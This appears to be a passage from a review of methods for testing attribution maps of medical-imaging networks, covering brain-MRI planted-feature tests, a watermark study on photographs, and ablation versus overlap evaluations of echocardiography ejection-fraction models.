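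For these tasks, the researchers measured the share of a map's total score, ignoring signs, that fell inside the two regions combined. SmoothGrad again did well. But this measure cannot show whether a map highlighted both regions, since a map with its entire score on the caudate would get 100 per cent. Such a map might even be correct, because networks predicted 88 per cent of the variance in the caudate's volume but only 41 per cent of the variance in the area of the gyrus rectus, so a network could have relied mostly on the caudate.

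The researchers then trained a network to predict the total volume of white matter lesions, which appear as bright spots on one type of MRI scan. The network explained 93 per cent of the variance. An automatic program had outlined each person's lesions, and SmoothGrad's maps matched these outlines better than the other methods' maps did. The maps were less sharp for individual people than they had been for single regions. The target was also the raw lesion volume, not corrected for features that vary with it, so the network could have used some of those features too. The corrected targets were designed to remove this ambiguity.

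Siegel and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they repeated their main analysis with a different network design, but not when they tested photographs. On 7,769 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation did well and SmoothGrad did comparatively badly. The researchers conclude that the methods that failed on brain scans suit photographs, which have sharp edges and distinct objects.

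This may be right, but the two tests did not measure quite the same thing. For photographs, the researchers assumed that the network uses the outlined object, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a classifier can also use the surroundings. The researchers also processed the scores differently, discarding negative ones for photographs but taking absolute values for scans. The reversal is good evidence that a method's performance on photographs does not carry over to brain scans, but weaker evidence about why.

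### When the planted feature is conspicuous

Adding a feature to the images is easier than correcting the target. Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) did this in *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning* for networks that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. They enlarged the ventricles in the images by giving neighbouring white matter the brightness of ventricle fluid. The proportion of this tissue they changed rose with age, from none in the youngest 5 per cent of people to all of it in the oldest 5 per cent.

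Integrated gradients matched the planted change best. The plain gradient, Guided BackProp and Guided Grad-CAM put most of their scores outside the brain. Setting the gradient's scores there to zero made it match far better, so much of its failure came from the empty background. The result is consistent with SmoothGrad's success in the UK Biobank tasks, because Guo and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad and Siegel's team did not test integrated gradients. Training on enlarged ventricles reduced the average error only from 4.87 to 4.33 years. This suggests that the network still used many other signs of age, and the scoring counts a map as wrong where it highlights them.

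A planted feature can also attract high scores just because it stands out. *Feature salience* tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs. In the second set it appeared on half of each, and the third set had none. Networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark. Their probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

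The maps hardly reflected whether the watermark had indicated the class in training or had appeared equally on cats and dogs. The study used integrated gradients, a version of SHAP, two versions of relevance propagation and DeConvNet. On test images with the watermark, its area scored about twice the image's average, whichever training set the network had learned from. Whether the test image had the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, while the choice of training set explained only 2 or 3 per cent.

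When the researchers reversed the colour code, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, two of the methods gave the watermark less than the usual share of the score, even though the picture itself had not changed. Methods that multiply by the input would be expected to behave this way.

*Feature salience* concludes that the maps depend mainly on what stands out in the image and only slightly on what the network learned. But the networks trained without watermarks performed slightly worse on images that had them (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark did affect their outputs, and part of its score may have been correct. The watermark barely affected the networks trained on the balanced set, whose performance was 0.89 with or without it. If an investigator had examined only a network that used the watermark, the maps would have seemed accurate. A known-answer test therefore needs a second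 network that does not rely on the planted feature, and the maps for the two networks should differ. Unaltered scans only partly avoid this problem because lesions also stand out.

### From built tasks to brain age

Siegel and colleagues hoped that a method which succeeds on a range of built tasks will also work where nobody knows the answer. Their final test used a network that estimates age from unaltered scans. They took the 17 highest-scoring regions on each person's map and counted how many were among the 17 that a large review had linked to ageing. Choosing 17 of the 101 regions at random would match about 17 per cent of that list. SmoothGrad's maps overlapped well with it.

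This result shows that the maps are plausible, as Siegel and colleagues say, but not that they are correct. The review lists places where brains change with age, and a network need not use all of them. A picture of where brightness correlates with age, made without any network, would probably match the list too. The corrected targets were also much simpler than age, because nearly all the information about them was in one place and nothing could replace it. Many related changes reveal a person's age, and a network may combine them or use one in place of another. SmoothGrad's hit rate of 99 per cent is strong evidence that it can find a single compact source, but the evidence is weaker for targets with several sources.

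Siegel and colleagues computed maps for 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy people, using a network that estimates age. According to relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and Guided BackProp, the ventricles mattered more in patients. According to SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and gradient times input, they mattered less. The first result suggests that the network wrongly treated enlarged ventricles as a sign of ageing, and the second suggests that it had learned to discount them.

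The researchers say that the two accounts cannot both be true. They could be if the estimated age rises with ventricle size and then levels off. Large ventricles would then raise the estimate well above what average ones would give, even though the gradient was close to zero. But DeepLIFT, which compares each scan with an average scan, agreed with SmoothGrad, so the levelling off cannot be the whole explanation. The built tasks are a reason to trust relevance propagation less here. A more direct test would be to shrink the ventricles in the patients' scans to normal size and see whether the estimated age falls.

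### Overlap with an expert's outline

For many medical networks, an expert has already marked the region that ought to matter. One example is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle, its main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat. Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026), in *The segmentation ceiling*, define it as

EF = 1 − (smallest volume / largest volume)

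If the ventricle holds 120 ml when full and 48 ml after contracting, the ejection fraction is 60 per cent. To measure it from an ultrasound video, a doctor finds the frames where the ventricle is largest and smallest and traces its outline in both.

Researchers often check whether a network's maps fall inside such an outline. Some measures, such as those in *READ* (2026), count how often the highest score falls inside the marked area, or calculate the share of the total positive score that falls there. None of these calculations uses the network's output, so a high overlap cannot establish that the output depends on the marked area. A network also need not work the way a doctor does. Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues gave a network computer-drawn outlines of the ventricle as an extra input, and its estimates did not improve.

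Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, compared the overlap between attribution maps and the ventricle with a direct measurement of dependence. They trained two networks to estimate ejection fraction on a public collection of 10,030 heart videos. The average error was 4.69 percentage points for R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, and 6.82 for VideoMAE, a transformer. They used Grad-CAM for R(2+1)D and a method that combines attention weights with gradients for VideoMAE. Both methods produce maps on a 7-by-7 grid. To measure overlap, they kept the top 30 per cent of the scores in each frame and calculated the share that fell inside the ventricle.

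Han and Kim put random maps through the same procedure to measure the level expected by chance, which studies usually take to be the ventricle's share of the picture. The result was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles cover less of the grid. The measured level can differ from the ventricle's share of the picture because a cell counts as ventricle if more than 20 per cent of it lies inside the outline. A ventricle with an area of five cells might therefore count as eight of the 49 cells, or 0.163.

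Even a measured chance level is easy to exceed if the random maps have no preferred position. Kuturin and colleagues note that studies of where people look in photographs have long corrected for the tendency of objects to be in the middle. Heart videos of this kind all show the same view. Suppose the ventricle always covered the same eight cells. A fixed map that marked those cells and seven others would have an overlap of 8/15, or 0.53, which is 3.3 times chance, without using the video or the network. Real ventricles vary in position, so a fixed map would do somewhat worse, but it would still be a more demanding control than random maps.

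### Replacing the ventricle

VideoMAE's overlap was 3.55 times the measured chance level and R(2+1)D's was 4.20 times, a difference of 18 per cent. To find out how much each network depends on the ventricle, Han and Kim replaced every pixel in the ventricle's cells with a pixel drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound picture. They avoided black because it can act as a signal. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of other cells. The measure of dependence for each video is

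u = |EF(ventricle replaced) − EF(original)| − |EF(control replaced) − EF(original)|

For example, if the estimate is 60 for the original video, 48 with the ventricle replaced and 62 with the control cells replaced, u is 12 − 2 = 10. Subtracting the change caused by replacing the control cells removes the effect of replacing cells in general.

| | VideoMAE, adults | R(2+1)D, adults | R(2+1)D, children |
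|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as a multiple of chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control's | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Cases where neither region mattered | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases, as a multiple of chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| AUC of the overlap score | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Replacing the ventricle changed VideoMAE's estimate twice as much as replacing the control cells did. For R(2+1)D, it changed the estimate six times as much as replacing the control cells. The overlap scores ranked the two networks correctly but greatly understated the gap between them. R(2+1)D's overlap was also higher for children than for adults, even though it depended less on the ventricle in children.

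A network might ignore the ventricle and use some other region, which the map correctly highlights. To test for this, Han and Kim also replaced the cells that the map had selected outside the ventricle, a procedure they call symmetric ablation. Only the map's region mattered in 3.3 per cent of cases for VideoMAE and 4.8 per cent for R(2+1)D, so this rarely happened. In 62 per cent of cases for VideoMAE and 13 per cent for R(2+1)D, neither region had an appreciable effect. VideoMAE's maps overlapped the ventricle almost as much in those cases as they did overall.

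The last row of the table gives the AUC, or area under the curve, for using overlap to identify the cases in which a network depends on the ventricle. Han and Kim labelled a case as dependent if u was above a fixed percentile. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dependent case has a higher overlap than a randomly chosen non-dependent case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overlap was useless for identifying dependent cases with VideoMAE and modestly informative with R(2+1)D.

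Random replacement pixels make u a noisy measurement, so the researchers repeated the whole procedure with new pixels and new control cells. The estimated reliability was between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 means no noise, which means that noise does not explain the low AUC.

The difference in overlap between the networks may come partly from their different attribution methods. Its size is also uncertain. The raw overlaps for three trained copies of VideoMAE average 0.497, which is 3.0 times 0.164, not 3.55 times. Averaging the ratio case by case might explain the discrepancy. If the ratio were 3.0, the networks would differ by about 39 per cent, still far less than threefold.

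The control cells were also an imperfect match, because they were scattered while the ventricle is compact, and because the researchers drew them only from cells that the map had not selected. Han and Kim also recommend the AUC because it varied one-eighth as much as overlap across the three copies of VideoMAE. But all three AUCs were between 0.508 and 0.515, which is close to chance, and a score that stays near chance can be expected to vary little.

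### Two frames or all thirty-two

Experts outlined the ventricle in only two frames of each video. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in just those frames, VideoMAE's estimate changed by 1.73 percentage points, compared with 1.82 when they replaced the control cells. In 95 per cent of cases, neither region appeared to matter. This test alone would have suggested that the network does not use the ventricle.

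Replacing the same kind of region in all 32 frames led to the opposite conclusion, with the ventricle having twice the control's effect. When only two frames are changed, the other 30 still show the ventricle and can make up for the loss. Both measurements are correct, but the two-frame version measures whether the network needs the ventricle in those particular frames. The maps were consistent with this, since the two frames that define the ejection fraction received 0.985 times the score that an even spread over the video would have given them.

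### What a null result leaves open

If replacing the ventricle does not change the estimate, the network may be getting equivalent information elsewhere. Han and Kim give the example of the surrounding heart muscle, which moves with the ventricle's wall. Symmetric ablation covers this possibility only if the map selects the muscle. VideoMAE was also the less accurate network, and if its estimates vary little from video to video, replacing any region may have little effect.

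According to Han and Kim, the replacement destroys the ventricle's structure but preserves its brightness and position, so their test would miss a network that relies only on where the dark area is. It is doubtful that the brightness stays the same, however, because the new pixels come from outside the ventricle and could make a dark chamber lighter. Comparing replacements that match the chamber's brightness with ones that do not would help to separate the effect of structure from that of brightness.

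A sufficiency test would help here too. *AI-Based Detection of Temporal Changes in MR-Linac Images* (2026) uses both a sufficiency test and a removal test on a network that compares prostate scans taken during radiotherapy. The researchers blanked out the prostate or the bladder to test removal, and kept only those organs to test sufficiency. They also covered each organ with a rectangular box, which hides the outline that a close-fitting mask would leave visible. If a network for the heart videos performed well with only the ventricle, and equally well with only its surroundings, it could make the same estimate from either.
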